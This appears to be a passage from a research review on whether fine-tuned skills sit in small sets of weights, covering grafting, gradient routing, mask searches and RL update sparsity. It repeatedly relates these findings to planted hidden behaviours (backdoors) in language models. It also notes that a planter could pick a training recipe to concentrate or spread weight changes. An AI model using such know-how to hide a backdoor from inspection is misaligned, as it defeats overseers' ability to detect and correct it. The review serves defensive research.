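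Someone planting a hidden behaviour could perhaps also choose the weights at random, although none of these random-mask experiments used a trigger. Few weights would change, but those changes would be unusually large. In the calculation above, training 1% of the weights moves the model about ten times as far from its starting point overall. Xu and Zhang also found that models trained with sparser masks ended further from their starting points.

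### Routing knowledge to set parameters

The methods so far apply one mask to a whole task. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name that applies a different mask to each kind of training example, so that different data trains different parts of the network. The network computes its output as usual. During backpropagation, the training program multiplies the gradient at each chosen neuron by a mask value m. If m is 0, the neuron still affects the output, but no gradient from that example passes through it to the weights that feed it. All parts of the network therefore run together, as they would in a model with a hidden behaviour.

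The first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder on the second 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Restricting the training data would not have had this effect by itself, because an autoencoder trained on only one set of digits still reconstructs the other well.

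They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single entry of each token's list in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. It makes the method useful when labels are incomplete, but deleting what the model learned about California could also affect what it learned about Oregon.

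Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories, aiming to remove a chosen subject. Stories that mention forests or trees made up a fifth of the data. They routed selected words from these stories to the extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the subject better than every alternative they tried, including leaving the labelled stories out of training. The deletion did some damage to the rest of the model, which they repaired with very few further training steps.

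The method can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. In a simple grid game, Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to move to two kinds of square, with a separate module for each. Switching off one module steered the network towards the other kind of square, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops this into selective gradient masking, which blocks updates to parameters instead of blocking gradients at neurons. The method assigns some parameters to hold the knowledge to be removed, in this case biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. Deleting these parameters removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did, for the same loss of performance on other text. The filters tested included a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

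Selective gradient masking's advantage over filtering depends on the labels being imperfect. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model trains on it. With selective gradient masking, the designated parameters already predict such an article fairly well, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured the size of the updates and found that unlabelled biology text mainly changed the designated parameters. Some leakage to the other parameters remained, and the size of an update is only a proxy for how much knowledge ends up there. Compared with the original form of gradient routing, selective gradient masking let less biology reach the other parameters and did less harm to other skills.

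These experiments are the best demonstrations of isolation by design, but they required control over training from the start. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model has to work with features that many skills already share. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that models pruned to remove a concept can quickly relearn it, and suggest this may be because the exact subnetwork for a skill is very hard to find after training.

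### Networks trained to be sparse

An experimenter can also limit how many nonzero weights a model has without choosing what each one does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which most weights are zero and looks for circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. On simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Switching off a circuit's components severely impaired performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

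This supports localisation for simple behaviours in sparse models and suggests that dense models spread the same behaviours more widely. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for single weights. It explains a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in dense models. It also warns that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may miss what the weight does in other text.

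## Searches for a skill's location after fine-tuning

In the experiments above, researchers choose a set of weights and then train a behaviour into it. To test localisation, researchers instead fine-tune the whole model and then look for a small set of weights that carries what the model learned.

### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced a direct way to do this, called grafting. It combines a pretrained model's weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁ using a mask γ:

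θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ₁ + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ₀

The grafted model uses the fine-tuned value of each weight where the mask is 1 and the pretrained value everywhere else. It is not retrained afterwards. If it performs nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, the changes at the marked positions are enough for the task when the other weights keep their pretrained values.

The mask comes from a short search:

1. Rank the weights by how far fine-tuning moved them, and mark the top 0.001%. This is the starting mask γ₀.
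2. Give every weight a score S, and set γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ σ(S), where σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A very negative score leaves a weight's status as it was in γ₀, and a large positive one flips it.
3. Start with scores that flip almost nothing, then run 100 steps of gradient descent on the scores to lower the grafted model's loss on the task.

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news stories by topic. The final masks marked at most 0.01% of the weights, or under 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task tested. With 64 examples per class, three tasks fell just below that, at 93% to 94%.

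The table compares several ways to choose 0.01% of the weights. The Fisher scores come from the pretrained model. The last column shows the results of training only the weights in the learned region, starting from their pretrained values.

| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Graft, learned region | Graft, highest Fisher scores | Graft, random region | Learned region, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
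| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 92.2 |
| AG News (what is a story's topic?) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 91.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 87.4 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 78.1 |

The 95% figure slightly overstates the method's success, because the pretrained model could already do part of the work. A random graft of this size hardly changes the model, so it scores roughly the same as the pretrained model, which on SST-2 is already 84% of the fine-tuned accuracy. The learned graft recovers all of the improvement from fine-tuning on SST-2, about 94% of it on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP. The grafted and fine-tuned models also gave different answers to 11% of the QNLI questions, although their accuracy differed by only 3.3 points.

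These results are still strong for only 8,500 weights. Grafting the same number of weights, chosen only because they changed most during fine-tuning, worked much worse. Most of the weights the search chose were in the middle layers, and they were concentrated in attention value matrices, the first half of each neuron block, and normalisation layers.

More training data required larger regions, but not proportionally larger ones. With about ten times as many examples (50,000 per class), regions of 0.03% were enough to pass the 95% mark. GPT-2 needed regions of 0.05%, and three of its twelve tasks still ended slightly below 95%.

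### The optimiser and the frozen weights

Most of these experiments used plain SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, they found no sparse graft that worked well. This is probably because SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so most weights hardly move. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which evens out the steps and spreads the change over many more weights.

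Adding a penalty of 0.001 times the total movement of the weights restored good sparse grafts. With this penalty, moving a weight is worthwhile only if it lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. The same model can therefore learn the same task through changes concentrated in a few weights or spread across many, depending on the training recipe. Finding a skill in 0.01% of the weights after SGD gives little reason to expect the same in a model tuned the ordinary way. Someone planting a hidden behaviour could also choose a recipe that concentrates or spreads the change, whichever suits their purpose.

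AdamW did leave sparse regions in a model trained on eight tasks at once, even without any penalty. The team speculates that having to do well on several tasks leads the model to separate them. This case may be more relevant to a hidden behaviour, because a model has to learn that behaviour together with normal responses to prompts that lack the trigger. But none of the eight tasks involved a trigger.

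Another test zeroed the weights outside the region instead of returning them to their pretrained values. The skill disappeared, even when the region contained 90% of the weights. SparseGPT can delete half of a large model's weights without retraining, so a search designed for deletion would presumably do better. But pruned models still keep far more than 0.01% of their weights. Grafting therefore locates the *change* that fine-tuning made, and the skill still depends on the other weights.

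The changes that a graft leaves out also affect the model. On QNLI, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 10.2 percentage points after full fine-tuning and 1.0 in the grafted model. On SNLI, a related task with a different kind of sentence pair, the model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% and the grafted one 80.1%. A graft can thus reproduce a behaviour on the prompts used to test it and still miss other effects of the same fine-tuning.

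### Regions for several skills

For the model trained on eight tasks, the team searched for a separate region for each task, this time starting from an empty mask. The regions overlapped very little. Grafting one region improved its own task and a few similar ones, such as tasks that used two different sets of reviews, and did little for the rest. Combining the regions for a group of tasks recovered about 70% of the improvement on that group, and ten further steps of gradient descent on the combined mask raised this to about 80%.

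The small overlap between regions for different tasks does not by itself show that each skill has its own weights, because two unrelated sets of 0.01% of the weights would also share almost nothing by chance. It needs to be compared with the overlap between repeated searches for the *same* task. Panigrahi and colleagues say that regions found from different training sets for one task overlap a great deal, but they give no figure. Some of that overlap could come from the starting mask, since weights that move a lot in one run may do so in the next. When the team started the eight searches from the weights that had moved most overall, the regions for different tasks overlapped more and the separation between tasks weakened.

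They also used the regions to reduce forgetting. A model trained on QNLI and then on two other tasks fell from 88.0% to 67.5% on QNLI. Restricting each new task's training to weights outside the earlier tasks' regions kept the QNLI score at 86.5%. As with PackNet, this works only if the user says which task to run.

### Later work with larger units

*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) uses sparse regions to merge fine-tuned models. In one test with three tasks, the merged model kept 80% to 99% of the separately tuned models' scores. This is evidence that sparse regions are useful in practice, but the loss of a fifth of the score on one task suggests that the regions are incomplete or interfere with each other.

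The closest test on recent reasoning models grafts whole layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) identified a span of layers related to reasoning and copied all its weights from reasoning-trained models into matching instruction-tuned ones. In all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, this worked better than copying an equally wide span chosen by how far the weights had moved or by how the layers' activity had changed. The result extends grafting to newer models and a harder skill, but a span of layers is a large part of a model, so the experiment didn't test whether a sparse set of weights would be enough.

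Attention heads are a finer unit. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each head's importance by switching off many combinations of heads and fitting a sparse regression to the results. It reports that many capabilities depend on sparse sets of heads, that this localisation is stronger in larger models, and that some heads matter for every task. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers and a head has an inner dimension of 128, the head's four matrices contain about 2 million weights. A handful of heads is therefore a small share of the model's heads but contains far more weights than a grafting region.

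Removing heads can also improve a skill. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) chose up to three heads using one set of questions, then measured accuracy on another set with those heads removed. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where the accuracy of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Many of the other gains were only one to three percentage points.

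Nguyen and colleagues use a theoretical model to suggest how ordinary training could produce such a head. In the model, two tasks share an input that one needs and the other should ignore. Gradient descent puts the conflicting signal into one head, at a compromise strength, and removing that head helps one task and harms the other. The conflict is well localised, but the two skills are not isolated, because the same head affects both. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this happens in the language models.

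### Masks as a test of modularity

Researchers have also used masks to test whether networks separate their functions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) train a network, freeze its weights and then train a mask on one part of the task, with a penalty for each weight it keeps. The mask shows which weights are enough for that part. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and shows whether the remaining ones can still do the rest of the task.

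A recurrent network trained to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, learned addition twice in different weights instead of reusing the same weights for both. When researchers deleted the weights needed for one pair, the network's accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 2%, but it still got essentially every sum right for the other pair.

Another network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on a signal. The two operations used the same inputs and outputs, and they shared more weights, especially in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that shared inputs and outputs explain shared weights better than similarity between the tasks does. A hidden behaviour in a language model uses the same input and output layers as every other skill, so on this evidence it is likely to share some weights with them.

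A network may still use separate weights for rare combinations of inputs. The team trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then trained a mask on data that contained "jump" alone but none of its combinations. In a recurrent network, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. Those weights apparently served only the combinations, even though the same rules govern all commands. A trigger is also a special case that the model handles differently from similar inputs.

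These networks were small and had spare capacity. When Csordás and colleagues trained one on a sequence of tasks and froze each task's weights, new tasks shared few weights with old ones until a layer filled up, and then shared more. A language model trained on trillions of tokens may have less spare capacity, so its skills may share more weights.

### Removing particular facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched for weights whose removal deletes chosen facts, such as "a cafe is a restaurant". The search aims to remove few weights, make the model's answers about the target facts as uninformative as possible, and preserve its answers about other facts and its predictions on ordinary text. The table shows the average change in perplexity for seven sets of facts in GPT-2 small.

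| What the team removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4% of weights, random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| 1.4% of weights, learned | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 4.7% of neurons, random | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| 4.7% of neurons, learned | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

Removing the learned weights suppressed the target facts and had almost no effect on the other measures. Removing whole neurons did not achieve this, and it harmed other facts more than removing random neurons did, as we would expect from superposition.

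However, the learned subnetworks are surprisingly large. The percentages refer to the upper half of the model's layers, which hold about 42 million weights, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights. Each set contained only 11 to 19 facts with one-token answers. Specifying 19 answers takes about 300 bits, which would fit in 150 weights at 2 bits per weight. The mask must therefore include many more weights than the minimum needed to store the facts, perhaps including those the model uses to retrieve them.

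### Does the search find a mechanism or build one?

A mask search optimises for a result, so it may assemble a solution that the model never used. For example, Ramanujan and colleagues found masks that turned random, untrained networks into classifiers, an ability the networks did not have before masking. Grafting offers less freedom, but 8,500 weights can still be chosen from 85 million in about 2 to the power of 125,000 ways, so the choice alone could encode a good deal about the task.

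The most common control compares the mask with a random region of the same size. In tests by Panigrahi and colleagues and by Bayazit and colleagues, the learned regions easily outperformed the random ones, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But nobody optimised the random regions, so the comparison can't show whether learning the mask found an existing mechanism or built a new one.

Running the same search on a random network is a stricter control. *Break It Down* (2023) uses it because, if a mask could produce the same result in an untrained network, the result would not be evidence of what the trained network had learned. The equivalent for grafting would be to replace the fine-tuning changes with random changes of the same size. The failure with AdamW gives some reassurance that the search cannot build a skill out of just any set of changes, since it did not find a good sparse graft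 even when the model was fully fine-tuned.

Testing on new prompts or tasks helps rule out a mask that only fits its training examples. Bayazit and colleagues reworded the facts in 20 ways not used in the search, and the learned weight masks still suppressed them. They also removed a subnetwork linked to certain CommonsenseQA questions and then trained the model on that benchmark. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy on those questions was 14.4 points lower than in the intact model, compared with 3.2 points lower after removing random weights. When they trained all the remaining weights, accuracy was only 3.6 points lower, so the model could relearn much of what it had lost. Success on new examples doesn't settle the objection, though, because Ramanujan and colleagues' masks also worked on images that weren't used to find them.

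Most worryingly, when Bayazit and colleagues ran three searches for the same facts in the same model from different random starts, the searches chose mostly different weights. The resulting masks had a Jaccard index of only 3% to 4%, compared with about 0.7% expected by chance for masks of that size. Removing only the weights that all three searches chose raised perplexity on the target facts by 7.9, while removing every weight that any of them chose raised it by almost 2,000. A researcher who ran only one search could easily mistake one of many possible sets of weights for a fact's only location.

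Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated masks for the same pair of image classes had an average Jaccard index of 93%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since masks that keep most of a network overlap heavily. Two random masks that each keep 90% of the weights have an index of 82%. The masks also had different aims. A mask that preserves a function must keep every step the function depends on, but removing any one of them can suppress it, so more masks can succeed at suppression.

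*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports a similar problem for safety training. The sets of weights identified as important for refusing harmful requests overlapped only partly across datasets, with a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.72. The overlap was much lower after excluding weights that also matter for general use.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a mask changed how a network worked by applying it to half of the layers and leaving the other half intact. If it had, the two halves should no longer work together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a heavily overparameterised network, which may have been combining several alternative pathways that the half-mask cut in two. The argument from spare capacity relies on this kind of network, where masks are most likely to be misleading.

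Changing a behaviour by editing one place in a network is also weak evidence that the behaviour was located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted training methods to find the best edit at a given location in a language model. In their example, the best edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

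*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is the place where the model stores it. The test used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a 92.3% probability as the completion of a sentence about the Space Needle. Adding noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

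The experiments used ROME to change facts by making a low-rank update to one weight matrix in one layer. Each edit's score was the increase in the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. Edits to layer 6 scored 99% on average, and edits to other layers except the last scored over 96%. Yet tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that researchers usually edit.

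In most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and editing success was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, meaning that facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The pattern held for another model, another dataset and other editing methods, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. Even in the version of the task designed to resemble tracing most closely, adding the tracing result explained only about 3% more of the variation.

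Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually over the layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that tracing may still correctly show where information flows during a computation, but that this is a separate question from where to intervene.

The tests used short English statements and compared whole layers, so a more complex behaviour or a search over single weights might give a different result. If hidden behaviours work like these facts, a defender might be able to suppress one without finding where the model stores it. Suppressing it would then reveal little about its location, and the original weights behind it could still be in place.

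## Comparisons of weights before and after reinforcement learning

Grafting uses optimisation to find a few weight changes that are enough for a skill. A more direct method is to compare every weight before and after training and count how many changed. After reinforcement learning, the count can be surprisingly low. This looks like evidence for localisation, since the training could change every weight and nobody optimised a mask to select a few.

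### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of weights left unchanged, called update sparsity, was between 68.5% and 96.0% across seven training methods. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

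Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, although the normalisation layers hardly changed. The updates were sparse, but they had at least 99% of the highest possible rank, whereas LoRA updates are low-rank. This doesn't show that the new skill needs so many independent directions, because changing a random fifth of the entries in a large matrix by unrelated amounts would almost certainly produce a full-rank update too.

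The training data mattered more than the type of training. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, as reinforcement learning, but it left only 7% to 8% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. They suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to produce. A hidden behaviour often involves responses the model would not otherwise give, so planting one with supervised examples would probably change most of the weights.

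Even the sparsest of these updates involves far more weights than the grafting experiments did. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 4% is 280 million weights, about 33,000 times the 8,500 that carried a skill in RoBERTa.

### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to learn the task. They trained a model normally, marked the weights that had changed, then trained again from the original model with all other weights frozen. They used DPO and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate reasoning steps. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average than the normally trained ones (41.9 versus 40.3 for DPO, and 72.2 versus 69.8 for PRIME).

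The restricted and unrestricted models were also nearly identical, with 94.0% of their weights matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this match was guaranteed, because the restricted run froze weights that the unrestricted run had left unchanged. If the unrestricted DPO run left about 81% of weights unchanged, as a published model trained in a similar way did, then only about two-thirds of the weights that could differ matched.

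All the weights matched when the team allowed differences of up to 0.0001. But the learning rate peaked at 0.0000005, so a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. Many weights in the untrained model might pass the same test.

The experiment is good evidence that a sparse subnetwork can be trained, though the mask came from a complete training run, as in the original lottery-ticket experiments. It didn't include a random mask of the same size for comparison, so it can't show that these particular weights were needed.

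### How rounding hides small changes

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly changes a small subnetwork and leaves the other parameters "effectively inert". In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights.

Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 values between one power of two and the next. The gaps between these values grow with the size of the number, so a larger weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. A weight w must change by roughly |w|/256, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. With a typical step of 0.000003, this takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

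The exact number of steps depends on where the weight lies between two bfloat16 values. bfloat16 cannot store 0.02 exactly and rounds it to about 0.02002. A weight starting at 0.02 must therefore move 27 steps up or 14 steps down before it rounds to a different value.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each training step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. This is possible because the Adam optimiser, like AdamW, scales its steps so that a typical one is about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003, whether the gradients are large or small. About 95% to 98% of the weights were so large that rounding would usually erase a typical step.

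The 99% figure applies to single steps. More weights change over a whole run, because training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and add every update to it. The model computes with a rounded version of this copy, where a weight changes once enough small updates have added up.

If the steps vary in direction, they partly cancel. A weight that moves up or down at random for 400 steps typically ends about √400, or 20, steps from where it started. That may be enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02, but a weight of 0.1 needs a net movement of about 130 steps. Training could therefore update every weight and still leave the stored values of most large ones unchanged.

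Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation by raising the learning rate, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite a result from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that the sparsity mostly disappears in float32, which is more precise than bfloat16. The difference between a published bfloat16 model and its parent is still sparse, but that doesn't show that training updates were limited to the weights that changed.

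### The choice of test

The figures also depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference of 0.00001 or less. But near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.000008 apart, so a small weight can move to a new stored value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.1% of the weight's size. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than this, so their test counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical.

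The table shows how much a stricter test can matter. For the first three models, both figures come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who repeated their comparison with a tolerance of 0.00000001. For the last two, the first figure comes from *Sparsity Curse*, a study of model merging by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), and the second comes from Zhu and colleagues.

| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, stricter test |
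|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B, GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Across all the models Zhu and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from models trained on a mix of maths, code, science and other tasks, at least one of them for over 3,000 steps.

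The two kinds of training still differ clearly, but the cause is uncertain. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that reinforcement learning usually needs lower learning rates to remain stable, and this alone would hide more changes. Published models often differ in both learning rate and training data.

### A preference that remains across runs

Rounding does not fully explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter parent, using different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard index of 0.55 to 0.60, versus 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of the weight matrices. In a separate run, the same pattern appeared early and persisted as more weights changed.

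Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar overlap when they repeated a run with a different random seed. Each run changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of those had also changed in the other run, compared with 37% expected by chance. This corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.43, compared with 0.22 by chance.

However, these baselines treat every weight as equally likely to change, when rounding makes small weights more likely to change than large ones. Suppose half the weights in a model are small and change in 70% of runs, while the other half are large and change in 4%. Each run then changes 37% of the weights. Two independent runs would share about 66% of their changed weights, even if the changes were random within each half. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance.

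They also tested whether the overlap depends on the pretrained weights. In two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, they replaced some of the attention weights with different numbers that left the model's function unchanged, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 give the same product. After training, the overlap with an unmodified model fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. The pretrained values therefore help determine where the visible changes occur. But the replacement also changed which entries were small, so the test can't show whether the overlap depends on the size of the weights or on some larger structure.

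### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues favour the larger structure. Their Three-Gate Theory describes three influences on each update:

1. **A limit on the change in behaviour.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, so each step changes its output only slightly. If K is the largest allowed change, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, then the weights can move by at most about √(2K/μ). Here μ is the smallest sensitivity of the model's output to movement in the directions the update uses. Reducing K to a quarter halves the limit.
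2. **The structure of the pretrained model.** Each weight matrix has a few strong directions that account for much of its effect. Changes to these would alter the output a lot, so a limited update tends to use weaker directions.
3. **Rounding.** Bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the preference look like sparsity.

For the second influence, the paper uses a standard theorem about matrices. If θ is the largest angle by which an update rotates the strong directions, then

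sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

where ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the update and γ is the gap in strength between the weakest of the strong directions and the next one down. With an update of size 0.02 and a gap of 2, the rotation is at most 0.6 degrees. But this holds for *any* small update, including one from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning avoids the strong directions.

The measurements are better evidence. In two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar maths performance, the strong directions rotated much less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Visible changes also tended to fall outside the weights that contribute most to these directions. But those weights are likely to be large, so rounding may partly explain this pattern.

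The choice of weights made only a modest difference in training. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 320 steps with different masks and averaged its scores on four maths tests.

| Weights trained | Share of the weights in linear layers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 |
| Those most important to the strong directions | 50% | 53.8 |
| The other half | 50% | 55.4 |
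| Those the theory recommends | 74% | 56.2 |
| Random, with the same number in each layer as the recommended mask | 74% | 55.3 |

After 500 steps, the recommended mask scored 58.4, the random one 56.9 and full training 58.6. This gives the theory some support, but a random mask still did nearly as well, as in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

### Why shared regions count against separate storage

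The comparisons suggest that training on different tasks changes many of the same weights. Under the argument from spare capacity, we would expect the changed weights to be mostly different, because training would put a new behaviour in parameters that other skills do not use.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model once on general preference data and once on maths data. The general run changed 37% of the weights, including 67% of those the maths run changed. In the earlier comparison, where only the random seed differed, the overlap was about 60%, so switching the data did not reduce it. However, the maths run changed only 15% of the weights, and these may have been the ones that change most easily in any run.

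The figures from Wu and colleagues allow a similar comparison between two models with the same parent, DeepScaleR, which was trained on maths, and DeepCoder, which was trained on code. Of the weights, 18.5% changed in both models, 15.4% changed in only one or the other, and 66.1% changed in neither. Two unrelated sets of changed weights of these sizes would share only about 6.7% of the weights. About 82% of the weights that changed in the maths model also changed in the code model.

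Some of this overlap could come from a shared skill, since both tasks reward long, careful reasoning, and the size of the weights probably matters too. Still, the positions of the changed weights seem to depend heavily on the parent model and only partly on what the new model learned. Training in a hidden behaviour this way would probably change many of the same weights as harmless training. An inspector could not identify the behaviour from these positions alone, and restoring the old values might also undo other things the model had learned.

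Two tasks can change the same weights without interfering, because they can change them in different directions. Suppose one task changes two weights by 3 and −2, and another changes the same two weights by 2 and 3. Multiplying the two changes to each weight and adding the products gives 6 − 6 = 0, so the updates are orthogonal, meaning that neither has any component in the other's direction.

### Merging separately trained models

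Wu and colleagues combined such updates from two separate reinforcement learning runs. The merged models did badly, even though the two runs' updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

The table gives accuracy for two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones. Both pairs derive from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH.

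| Training | Test | Separate models | Average of their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GSM8K | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | MATH | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |

Averaging the two models trained by reinforcement learning produced a model worse than their common parent, so averaging damaged skills that the parent already had. The supervised pair did much better after averaging, although on MATH the merged model only matched the stronger of the two. Merging also hurt one pair of supervised models with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 45.3% on MATH after averaging, below the 49.0% average of the separate models.

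Wu and colleagues call this problem the "sparsity curse". They suggest that each reinforcement learning run produces a different fragile shortcut, and that averaging two shortcuts breaks both. Where training moved a weight in opposite directions in the two models, their merging method, SAR-Merging, keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It also drops some of the smaller changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. For the pair in the table, it raised accuracy to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, still below both separate models.

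Opposing changes do not fully explain why averaging the weights of the maths and code models lowered performance. The two models scored 32.9% and 36.6% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but the averaged model scored only 15.2%. They had moved just 1.9% of the weights in opposite directions, about a tenth of the weights that both had changed. If their changes had been unrelated, about half of the weights changed by both should have moved in opposite directions.

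Some of the scores also need checking. DeepCoder got 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the easier GSM8K, which suggests the format of its answers affected the marking. The paper also reports that two models, made by averaging different pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, got the same scores as each other to two decimal places on both maths tests. The size of the merging penalty is therefore uncertain.

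Merging is also a harsher test than most ways of planting a hidden behaviour, because it combines changes from models trained separately. A model that learns a hidden behaviour alongside its other skills can adjust the shared weights to suit both. But if the merging results are correct, an update that leaves most weights unchanged can still interfere with other skills.

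## Models with a planted hidden behaviour

Comparing weights shows which parameters training changed, but not which ones a behaviour depends on. To find those, researchers study models with a planted behaviour whose trigger they know. They run the same prompt with and without the trigger, then switch off or replace parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour depends on.

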